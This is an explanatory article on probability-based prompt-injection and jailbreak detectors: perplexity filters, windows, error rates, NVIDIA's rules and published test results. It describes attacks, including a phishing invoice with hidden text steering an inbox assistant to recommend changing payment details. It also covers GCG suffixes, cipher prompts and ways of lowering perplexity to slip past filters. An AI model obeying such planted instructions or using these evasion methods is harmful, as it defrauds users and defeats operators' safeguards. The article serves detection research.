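# Detecting prompt injection from token probabilities, and how attackers can shape those probabilities

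## Prompt injection, token probabilities and how a detector is scored

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Text from an untrusted source makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's or the software operator's. One defence is a detector, a program that computes a score for each incoming text and flags the text when the score passes a cut-off. Some detectors compute this score from a language model's token probabilities, for example from how improbable the incoming text is. Attackers can influence those probabilities because they write part of the text used to compute them.

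*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case from research by the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contains text hidden from the employee who receives it. The text instructs the assistant that summarises the employee's inbox to add a priority action to its summary, telling the employee to change the supplier's payment details. If the model complies, the employee reads the recommendation as the assistant's own and may wire money to the attacker. Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that paired a password-protected attachment for the human reader with a hidden instruction for the assistant. The sample email came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it past filters that judge a sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

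This injection is indirect because the attacker has no access to the assistant and only needs it to read a document. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types an instruction meant to override the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

Both attacks exploit how text reaches the model. The software joins the system prompt, the employee's request and the body of the email into a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the role tags that current systems use to divide this sequence into system, user, assistant and tool text. By convention, the model should use tool text, such as a retrieved web page, but never obey it. Only the model's training enforces this convention. The same layers process trusted and untrusted tokens, so the architecture has no hard boundary between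 instructions and data, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*.

Database engineers have solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a field of a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the value separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the value as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that an LLM offers no place to make this separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and he counts detection among the attempts to add a distinction between instructions and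 data to a technology that lacks one.

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a task as an instruction $u$ and data $x$, which the model receives joined together as $u \oplus x$. The attacker turns $x$ into contaminated data $x'$, which contains the original data and the attacker's own instruction, so the model receives $u \oplus x'$. The model computes the first token of its response from an internal state that depends on every earlier token, including the hidden block in the invoice case. Anything a defender measures in that computation therefore depends partly on what the attacker wrote.

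### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection; the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the developer's restrictions, whereas in an indirect injection a third party works against the user. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that the user is often also the one harmed by indirect injection. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking. NIST treats both as attacks by the primary user, and someone who overrides a system prompt to get a forbidden answer has done both.

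The difference matters for detection because much of the evidence on probability-based detectors comes from jailbreaks or plainly toxic requests. A jailbreak is a request for something forbidden, and a safety-trained model tends to respond by giving some probability to opening words such as "Sorry". The instruction in the invoice email is to add one more line to a summary. The model has no reason to refuse that, so a detector that looks for traces of refusal may find none. A jailbreak is also usually a whole prompt, whereas an injection can be a sentence or two inside a long, otherwise ordinary document, and the ordinary text also counts toward the score.

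Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found this kind of gap in three detectors released specifically for prompt injection. All three gave near-certain benign scores to injections that told a model to encode, reverse or translate its output. Biswas then varied whether the injected instruction was worded harmfully or innocuously and whether it appeared alone or inside a document, and concluded that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to instructions appearing where only data should be.

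Even among indirect injections, a detector that does well on one collection may do poorly on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the detector PIGuard caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and similar content. It also reports that detectors built for agents, which are LLM programs that call tools and act on the results, caught most injections in the agent benchmark AgentDojo but missed most in BIPIA.

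### From logits to probabilities

At each position in a text, an LLM computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens are enough to show the arithmetic, though real vocabularies have tens of thousands. With logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, changing one logit changes all of them. If the first logit rises from 2 to 3 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Wording that makes one opening of a response more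 likely therefore takes probability away from the other openings, including refusals.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability given the text before it:

$$s(x_t) = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With the original logits, the three tokens above have surprisals of 0.408, 1.408 and 2.408. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

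Perplexity extends this to a whole text. It is the exponential of the mean surprisal over the $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s(x_t)\right)$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has a mean surprisal of 1.408 and a perplexity of about 4.1, roughly as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity depends on both the text and the scoring model, so a different model will give the same email a different value. It is also an average, so a short odd passage can barely change the perplexity of a long text. Suppose an email has 490 tokens with a surprisal of 3 each and an injected passage of 10 tokens with a surprisal of 10 each. The passage raises the email's perplexity from 20.1 to 23.1.

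Surprisal and perplexity concern tokens that are actually there. Entropy describes the distribution before anyone picks a token, and measures how widely the probability spreads:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

The distribution 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 has an entropy of 0.832. Entropy over three tokens ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to $\ln 3 = 1.099$, when all are equally likely. A simpler summary is the largest probability, which is called the first-token confidence when measured at the first position of a response. Raising the first logit from 2 to 3, as above, increases the confidence from 0.665 to 0.844 and lowers the entropy from 0.832 to 0.524. The two usually move in opposite directions, though the entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

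### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Two rates then describe its performance:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{\text{attacks flagged}}{\text{all attacks}} \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) should be high and the false positive rate (FPR) low. Some authors report the false negative rate, the share of attacks missed, which is 1 minus the TPR.

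Suppose a detector gives three emails with injections the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three harmless emails the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three attacks and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, it raises no false alarms but catches only one attack. No threshold separates the two groups, because their scores overlap.

A defender often fixes the false positive rate first and accepts the detection rate that results. Biswas ran each detector on 399 harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that 99% of them stayed below, which allows about four false alarms in that set. This 1% false positive rate may not hold for texts unlike those prompts. When Biswas tested the same thresholds on other kinds of attack, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

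The AUC (AUROC in some papers) is a common way to judge a score without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless input. The six emails make nine pairs of one attack and one harmless email. The attack with score 0.9 ranks above all three harmless emails, the one with 0.6 ranks above two and the one with 0.2 ranks above one, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

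When the AUROC is below 0.5, attacks tend to score lower than harmless inputs. Lowering the threshold does not help, because it flags harmless inputs faster than attacks. The defender could flag low scores instead, but only if the reversal is stable. If the ranking is reversed for one family of attacks and correct for another, neither rule works for both, and the defender does not know in advance which family will arrive.

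An AUC also depends on what the tester counts as an attack, since a model may ignore an injection. Gupta and Tembey therefore split their attacks by outcome and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless controls. One of their methods, the Jacobian lens, translates a model's internal state into words the model might go on to produce. On one of the two models they tested, a detector built on this lens had an AUC of 0.788 for injections that failed and 0.519, close to chance, for those that succeeded. A single AUC for all attacks would have hidden the detector's poor performance on successful injections, which are the ones that cause damage.

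The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a 5% false positive rate (FPR) is too high for a service on which most prompts are benign, and reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%, 0.1% and lower. The paper studies toxic prompts rather than injection, but the same reasoning applies to both. LlamaGuard, a guard classifier (a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe), was right on 95.5% of the paper's ToxicChat test set, but a detector that never flagged anything would have been right on 92.9%, because 4,721 of the 5,083 prompts are benign. At an FPR of 1%, LlamaGuard caught 49.7% of the toxic prompts, and at 0.1% it caught 5.3%.

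*Passing the Test You Trained On* uses the TPR at 1% FPR for injection detectors for the same reason. Moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms, and an operator needs to know whether any setting catches a useful share of attacks while keeping false alarms rare. At their default thresholds, detectors in that study caught many AgentDojo injections but also flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs. How often an alarm is correct also depends on how rare attacks are in real traffic, which neither the TPR nor the FPR reflects.

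### Three kinds of score

One kind of score measures how probable the input text is. The defender runs the incoming email through a language model and computes its surprisal or perplexity, on the theory that attack text is often less predictable than ordinary prose. This theory holds much better for garbled strings produced by a search algorithm than for a fluent sentence asking for a change of payment details.

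Other detectors use the probabilities of the model's response instead of the probability of the email. They may measure the model's confidence in its first token, the probability of particular opening words, or the entropy over several tokens. Hu and colleagues first had a model answer each prompt 100 times and counted the refusals. This separated toxic from benign prompts fairly well but would take far too much compute in a running service. They then noticed that refusals tend to begin with the same few words, and that the logit of such a word at the first position of the response carries much of the same information as the refusal count, so they read that one logit instead of generating 100 responses.

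The third kind comes from a guard classifier, whose last step is also a softmax, but over labels such as "safe" and "injection". Biswas used the probability of the attack label as the score. LlamaGuard answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", so Hu and colleagues used the difference between the two words' logits as a graded score, to which they could apply any threshold. A classifier's probability need not match the actual frequency of attacks among inputs with that score, although trusting a low score assumes that it does.

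Much of the appeal of detecting prompt injection from token probabilities is that it takes little extra computation. An LLM has to compute logits to answer, so a detector that reads them from the model in use adds almost nothing, whereas Hu and colleagues estimate that using a separate LLM as the detector can double the computation per prompt. The extra step is also short in PIShield, which reads the model's internal state instead of its probabilities. Zou and colleagues measured it at 0.0001 seconds per prompt. Perplexity and first-token confidence also need no training on examples of attacks, only a sample of harmless inputs for setting the threshold. Guard classifiers do need training, but their makers have usually done it already, and the operator can install one without changing the model behind the application.

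Scores also differ in when they become available. A score for the input, or for the first token of the response, is available before the user sees any text or the agent calls a tool, so the software can still block the request. A score that needs the whole response may come after the user has seen the text. The software can compute entropy over several tokens while the model is still generating the response, and stop it partway through.

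NIST lists perplexity-based filters among its measures for deployed models. In the same document, it mentions an attack technique that searches for inputs that both work and have low perplexity.

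## Filters that measure how improbable the input text is

A perplexity filter runs incoming text through a language model and blocks it if the model gives it too low a probability. The idea arose in 2023 in response to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a jailbreak algorithm that Andy Zou and colleagues (not the group behind PIShield) published that July. GCG searches for a string of tokens that, when appended to a forbidden request, makes a safety-trained model answer it. It picks tokens only for their effect on the model, so the suffix is usually gibberish made of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code. A language model gives these tokens very low probabilities.

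### How a perplexity filter works

The filter needs a scoring model, which reads the text once and generates nothing. The filter takes the surprisal of each token under this model, averages the surprisals and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s(x_t) > T$$

Some authors put the threshold on perplexity instead, which gives the same result. For example, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 flags the same texts as a mean surprisal threshold of 6.91 nats.

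Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter on five small chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so none of the unmodified requests triggered the filter. When they added GCG suffixes, at most 1% of the requests got past the filter on any model.

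The filter also rejected an average of 6.3% of the harmless prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The rate ranged from 2.7% with the model Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna. The threshold guaranteed no false alarms only on AdvBench, whose short English requests are much more uniform than what users type. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one in ten benign queries untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

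Operators who reach their model through a company's API often cannot see the probabilities of input tokens, so they need a separate scoring model. They usually choose GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) still includes a GPT-2 filter among the defences it tests, and sets the threshold the same way Jain and colleagues did. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues instead built a scorer without a neural network, using short token sequences from a trillion tokens of text.

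### Why filters use windows

As with the 500-token email described earlier, averaging over the whole text can hide a short improbable passage. Suppose a prompt contains 180 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each (a nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural) and 20 gibberish tokens with a surprisal of 8 nats each. The mean surprisal is

$$\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 8}{200} = 3.5$$

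and the perplexity is $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. Without the gibberish it would be about 20. Many harmless prompts have a perplexity of 33, so no practical threshold would flag this one. The 20 gibberish tokens alone have a perplexity of $e^8$, or about 2,981.

A windowed filter therefore divides the text into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each and flags the whole text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. If windows of 20 tokens do not overlap and the gibberish falls half in one and half in the next, each has a mean surprisal of 5.5 and a perplexity of only 245. Windows of 10 tokens avoid this, because at least one always lies wholly inside the gibberish. However, rare words raise the perplexity of a shorter window more. If an unusual surname takes up three tokens with a surprisal of 15 each, and the tokens around it have a surprisal of 3, a window of 10 tokens has a perplexity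 of 735 and a window of 20 has one of 122.

Jain and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench. The filter blocked every prompt with a GCG suffix. The average share of AlpacaEval prompts it rejected rose from 6.3% to 8.9%, and from 5.7% to 16.2% with the model Guanaco.

Long documents make false alarms much more common, because each additional window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If a harmless window exceeds it with probability $p$, a harmless document with $N$ windows triggers the filter with probability

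$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives this formula for a detector of injections that stay dormant until the user mentions something the attacker has chosen. The detector is a text classifier that does not use perplexity, but it also flags a document based on its highest-scoring window. It divides a 2,000-word document into 402 overlapping windows, so by the formula, a false positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. The formula assumes that windows are independent, which overlapping windows are not, but the measured false positive rate also rose with document length. At a fixed threshold, the detector flagged 6.4% of harmless documents with 20 words, 30.6% of those with 100 words and all of those with 2,000 words.

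The detector still ranked documents of the same length almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 at 2,000 words. The fault therefore lay in using one threshold for every length. Solving the formula for the rate per window shows how strict the threshold has to be for long documents:

$$p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the operator accepts per document. For a rate of 1% over 402 windows, $p$ must be about 0.0025%, or one harmless window flagged in every 40,000. The operator needs a large sample of harmless text to estimate a rate that low.

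### Adding the length of the prompt

Rare words and short prompts cause false alarms even without windows. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) studied this in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, using GPT-2 to score the prompts. They generated 1,407 prompts with the GCG code and compared them with about 175,000 harmless ones, including questions about passages of text, requests for Python code and people's messages to GPT-4. They also included 79 human-written jailbreaks. They counted a prompt as an attack if it was intended as one, whether or not it worked on any model.

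Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that Alon and Kamfonas treated as real attacks exceeded 200. The prompts they excluded were placeholders that ended in one repeated punctuation mark and did not work as attacks. These had a perplexity below 18 because a repeated symbol is easy to predict.

Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. They tended to be single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or non-English words. Perplexity could not be calculated for some one-word messages, such as "ok" and "continue", because there was no preceding text from which to predict the word. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a filter using perplexity alone would reject too many legitimate requests.

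They noticed, however, that most of these harmless prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is always fairly long because it contains a complete request and a suffix. They therefore trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. The classifier can flag a 50-token prompt with a perplexity of 2,000 and ignore a three-token prompt with the same perplexity.

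To compare it with a plain threshold, Alon and Kamfonas used the $F_2$ score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (another name for the true positive rate) and gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On held-out prompts, a perplexity threshold of 1,000, which was close to the best possible, had an $F_2$ of 87.2%. The classifier had an $F_2$ of 94.2%, or 99.1% without the handwritten jailbreaks. It caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks. With that recall, an $F_2$ of 99.1% requires almost no false alarms, so adding prompt length to perplexity solved the false-alarm problem that Alon and Kamfonas had found, at least for harmless prompts like theirs.

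The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test. They used ordinary sentences, and their perplexity and length fell in the same range as those of harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas write that every missed attack was handwritten, but their results table also includes four missed GCG prompts.

### Finding the improbable tokens

The filters described so far classify each prompt as a whole. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) try to label each token as ordinary or adversarial, which also shows an operator where the attack is. Ordinary text contains some improbable tokens, such as names and technical terms, so high surprisal alone doesn't show that a token is adversarial. Hu, Wu and colleagues assume that adversarial tokens are contiguous, so they treat an improbable token as stronger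 evidence of an attack when its neighbours are improbable too.

They compare two explanations for each token $x_i$. If the token is ordinary ($c_i = 0$), its probability $p_{0,i}$ is the one that the language model gives it. If it is adversarial ($c_i = 1$), they assume that the attack algorithm picked it at random from all printable tokens, so its probability $p_{1,i}$ is 1 divided by the number of such tokens. Their first algorithm looks for the labels that minimise the following cost:

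$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i \log p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1} - c_i| + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The first sum is the total surprisal of the text under the chosen labels. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ wherever the label changes from one token to the next, which discourages isolated labels. The third adds $\mu$ for each token labeled adversarial, so a negative $\mu$ favors that label. Hu, Wu and colleagues use $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$ by default.

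Suppose there are 22,000 printable tokens. A token picked at random then has a surprisal of 10, and with $\mu = -1$ the adversarial label has a penalty of 9 per token. The penalty for the ordinary label is the token's surprisal under the language model. For one rare token with a surprisal of 15 in the middle of a sentence, the adversarial label would reduce the penalty by 6, but the two changes of label would add 40, so the token stays ordinary. For 20 tokens in a row with a surprisal of 12 each, the adversarial label reduces the penalty by 60, which outweighs the 40 for the two changes. At the end of the prompt, where GCG puts its suffix, there is only one change, which adds 20. A run of seven tokens with a surprisal of 12 is then long enough to be labeled adversarial, whereas in the middle of a document it takes 14.

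The gibberish in the earlier example had a surprisal of only 8 nats per token. This algorithm would label such tokens ordinary, however long the run, because that label carries a lower penalty, although their perplexity over a window would be 2,981. The method is designed for text that appears almost random under the language model's probabilities.

The size of $\lambda$ determines how much a token's neighbours affect its label. At $\lambda = 0$ the algorithm labels each token independently. If $\lambda$ is extremely large, every token gets the same label, and the method becomes a filter on the perplexity of the whole text. The first token nearly always looks improbable because it has no context, so Hu, Wu and colleagues give it the same probability under both explanations. Its label then depends only on the second token.

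The second algorithm, a probabilistic graphical model, uses the same cost to express uncertainty. It gives each possible labelling of the text a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so the labelling that the first algorithm chooses is also the most probable. It finds the probability that a particular token is adversarial by adding up the probabilities of all the labellings that mark that token as adversarial. The algorithm also computes the probability that the text contains at least one adversarial token.

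A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible labellings, too many to check one by one, so both algorithms use dynamic programming. They go through the text from left to right and store one running value for each of the two labels, which is enough because the penalty depends only on adjacent tokens. A second pass from right to left then recovers the labels or their probabilities. The running time is proportional to the length of the text.

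Hu, Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, using the smallest version of GPT-2 as the scoring model. Both algorithms classified every prompt correctly. They also found about 98% of the adversarial tokens, and about 90% of the tokens they flagged were adversarial. Llama 2, a larger model, located the suffixes more exactly than GPT-2 did.

The test was easy in one respect, because its harmless prompts were plain English requests, without the code, mathematics and fragments of conversation that caused most of Alon and Kamfonas's false alarms. The second algorithm's probabilities also depend heavily on its assumptions. In one example, it put the chance that a prompt with a suffix contained no adversarial tokens at about $10^{-27}$, which is correct only if every token comes either from ordinary language or from a random draw. A fluent malicious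 instruction resembles ordinary language, so the model would label it ordinary.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes another way to locate an injected passage. The method would treat the surprisals of successive tokens as a signal, use a Fourier transform to look for rapid fluctuations, and apply a statistical test to find where the average level changes. Munirathinam expects an injection inside a harmless document to produce a spike because its vocabulary and purpose differ from those of the surrounding text. He has not implemented the method, so he has no results showing whether a readable injection produces such a spike.

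### The two rules in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's software library for adding checks to LLM applications. One check uses an LLM to classify each user message as safe or unsafe, which is expensive. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents two perplexity rules as a cheaper and faster alternative that can stop a prompt before any LLM call. Both rules use a larger version of GPT-2 as the scoring model.

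NVIDIA's prefix and suffix rule computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of any input longer than 20 words, and flags the input if either exceeds 1845.65. *Jailbreak Protection* reports that the rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of harmless ones. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the 49 detections follow from that choice and don't show how many new GCG prompts the rule would catch. The false positive rate is better evidence because NVIDIA didn't use the harmless prompts to set this threshold. The rule also doesn't check the middle of the text, where an injection in a document may well be.

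The length-per-perplexity rule divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags the input if the result exceeds 89.79. An input with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 150, so the rule flags it. A GCG prompt with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 2,000 scores 0.1 and passes. Unlike the prefix and suffix rule, which flags improbable text, this rule flags long, predictable text. It is therefore suited to detecting handwritten jailbreaks, which often run to several paragraphs of fluent prose.

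NVIDIA derived the threshold from a mixture of public datasets, on which the scores were as follows.

| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The threshold is the mean score of the jailbreaks. A few very high scores pull this mean far above the median, so most jailbreaks fall below the threshold. The rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of harmless inputs. Lowering the threshold to the median would catch half of the jailbreaks but raise the false positive rate to between 7.44% and 25%. When NVIDIA's staff inspected the false alarms, they found some mislabelled examples and many texts that resembled system prompts. They consider the rule generally safe for simple question answering and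 for applications that answer questions by looking up documents.

NVIDIA warns that both rules are for English only and produce significantly more false positives on other languages and code. For the prefix and suffix rule, this agrees with what Alon and Kamfonas found, since GPT-2 learned mainly from English web pages and gives such text a high perplexity. The reason is less clear for the other rule, because a high perplexity lowers its score. A company whose customers write in several languages, or whose assistant reads source code, cannot rely on the published error rates for either rule.

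The rules are also slower than a filter that reuses the main model's probabilities. In NVIDIA's measurements on prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the check averaged 2.1 seconds on a CPU and 0.12 seconds on a GPU. NVIDIA recommends running the check on a separate server in production, and the library lets requests through if that server is unreachable.

### Results on indirect injection

All these results come from jailbreaks, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, tests a filter on indirect injection. In the test, an assistant with access to the user's email retrieves an attacker's message, which tries to make the assistant send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scores only the retrieved email, because the attacker controls no other part of the prompt. Scoring the email alone also keeps the system prompt and the conversation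 from diluting the score.

The researchers generated injections with three automated methods and set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless emails. One method produces gibberish much like GCG suffixes. The filter caught 75% of these attacks when the target was Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% when it was Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers compared window sizes, 20 tokens worked best, catching 90.5% of the gibberish attacks at the same false positive rate. They warn, however, that a single threshold and window size may not suit every topic, because code, mathematics and web addresses, which are common in email, naturally have a high perplexity.

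The other two methods produce injections in readable language, and the filter caught none of them on either model. The most effective of these injections succeeded in 82% to 98% of attempts against an undefended model. The researchers had not optimised any of the attacks against the filter, so the readable injections evaded it without any adjustment. Jain and colleagues had earlier given GCG low perplexity as a second objective, which made its suffixes much less effective.

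## How an attacker's wording changes perplexity

When Jain and colleagues gave GCG low perplexity as a second goal, they turned it into a detection-aware attack, which is designed both to work on the model and to get past the detector. Write $s(x)$ for the detector's score on an input $x$, here a perplexity, and $t$ for its threshold. The attacker needs one $x$ that meets two conditions:

$$\text{the attack succeeds on } x \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(x) < t$$

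A filter is secure only if no input can both pass it and make the model follow the injected instructions. A high true positive rate can't establish this, because testers measure it on a fixed collection of attacks and an attacker can write a new one. An insecure filter may still be useful if such inputs are rare or hard to find. How hard they are to find depends mostly on whether the attack is in plain language or needs gibberish.

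### Injections in plain language

The instruction in the invoice email is grammatical, uses common words, and is about payment, like the rest of the email. It is therefore about as predictable to a language model as the sentences around it, so the attacker meets the second condition without trying.

The sentence would have had the same perplexity if the employee's manager had written it in the same place, because the writer's authority to change a supplier's payment details is not part of the calculation.

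Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, tested perplexity filters on injections of this kind. They took seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and planted a second task in the text the model had to process. Their injection combined several existing handwritten tricks, without algorithmic tuning. It worked well, with the models' responses scoring an average of 0.78 out of 1 for agreement with those they gave when asked to do the planted task directly.

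The filter used a version of Llama 2 as its scoring model. For each task, Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of a sample of 100 clean texts. On other clean texts it flagged up to 4%. It missed the following shares of injections:

| Task the user wanted done | Missed, whole text | Missed, windows |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 77% | 40% |
| Natural language inference | 83% | 57% |
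| Summarisation | 97% | 75% |
| Sentiment analysis | 100% | 94% |
| Grammar correction | 100% | 99% |
| Hate detection | 100% | 99% |
| Spam detection | 100% | 99% |

The averages are 94% for the whole text and 80% for windows. Liu and colleagues explain that text containing an injection still reads well, so its perplexity is low. The differences between tasks probably come from the clean texts. Text messages and sentences that need grammar correction are already irregular, so a threshold that lets 99% of them through has to be high, and a well-formed English instruction easily falls below it.

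These 2023 figures come from models that are long out of date, but the result has held up. In Google's 2025 test on Gemini, described above, the filter caught none of the readable injections.

An algorithm can also improve an injection without making it look strange. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) describes a method that generates direct injections in natural language. Their perplexity under GPT-2 is of the same order of magnitude as that of handwritten injections.

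Even when malicious text starts with a higher perplexity, an attacker may be able to lower it easily. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies injections in documents that a system retrieves to answer a question, and compares 100 malicious documents with 100 clean ones under GPT-2. The malicious documents had higher perplexity at first. A simple change to their text lowered it below that of the clean documents, without altering their meaning or making the system less likely to retrieve them. After that change, a filter that flags high perplexity would be more likely to flag the clean documents than the malicious ones.

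### Jailbreaks that look ordinary, or more than ordinary

Evidence from jailbreaks is similar but varies more between types of attack. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a perplexity filter as a baseline for its own detector, which reads the first token of the response. The tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families.

One study divided 28 hand-written attacks into two groups. Attacks in the first group exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. On these, the perplexity filter had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53, so it was no better than random guessing at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Attacks in the second group put a request into a form that safety training didn't cover, and the filter's AUC on them was about 0.68. On prompts from AutoDAN, an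 algorithm that evolves readable jailbreaks, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.82.

The strangest result was that cipher prompts, which put the forbidden request in code, almost always had lower perplexity than harmless prompts, even though coded text might seem improbable. The AUC was between 0.007 and 0.027, so the harmless prompt had the higher perplexity in at least 97 of 100 random pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the cipher prompts' fixed format and worked examples. Such text is easy for a language model to predict once the pattern is established.

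Flagging low perplexity instead would catch the cipher prompts but miss GCG suffixes. A filter with both an upper and a lower limit would catch both, but it would also raise false alarms on forms, boilerplate and other repetitive text. It would still do little about the first group of hand-written prompts, whose perplexities overlap with those of harmless ones, and an attacker blocked by both limits can switch to prompts like these.

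Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them against six models. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 test records, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to evade a filter. This is less surprising because the audit covers "semantic" jailbreaks, which Pratap and colleagues define partly as having perplexity in the range of ordinary text. The result does show that an attacker can find prompts in public sources that this detector misses.

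*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) compares how several attack algorithms perform when a defender discards the prompts with the highest perplexity. Raising the cut from 10% to 20% reduced the number of remaining GCG prompts from 424 to 213, but the number of remaining AutoDAN prompts fell only from 1,040 to 1,038. Among the prompts that remained after the 20% cut, 28.6% of GCG's and 40.4% of AutoDAN's were successful jailbreaks.

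### Optimising for two goals at once

Attacks like GCG are harder to hide, because the gibberish is what makes them work. To get one past a filter, the attacker can look for a string $x$ that minimises a sum:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(x) + \lambda \log \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{attack}}$ is typically the surprisal of the attacker's desired response given $x$, so it is low when the target model is likely to produce that response. The log-perplexity is the mean surprisal of the input itself, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reducing it counts relative to reducing the attack loss.

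Suppose the attacker has three candidate strings. Their attack losses in the table correspond to probabilities of 82%, 37% and 2% that the model gives the response the attacker wants.

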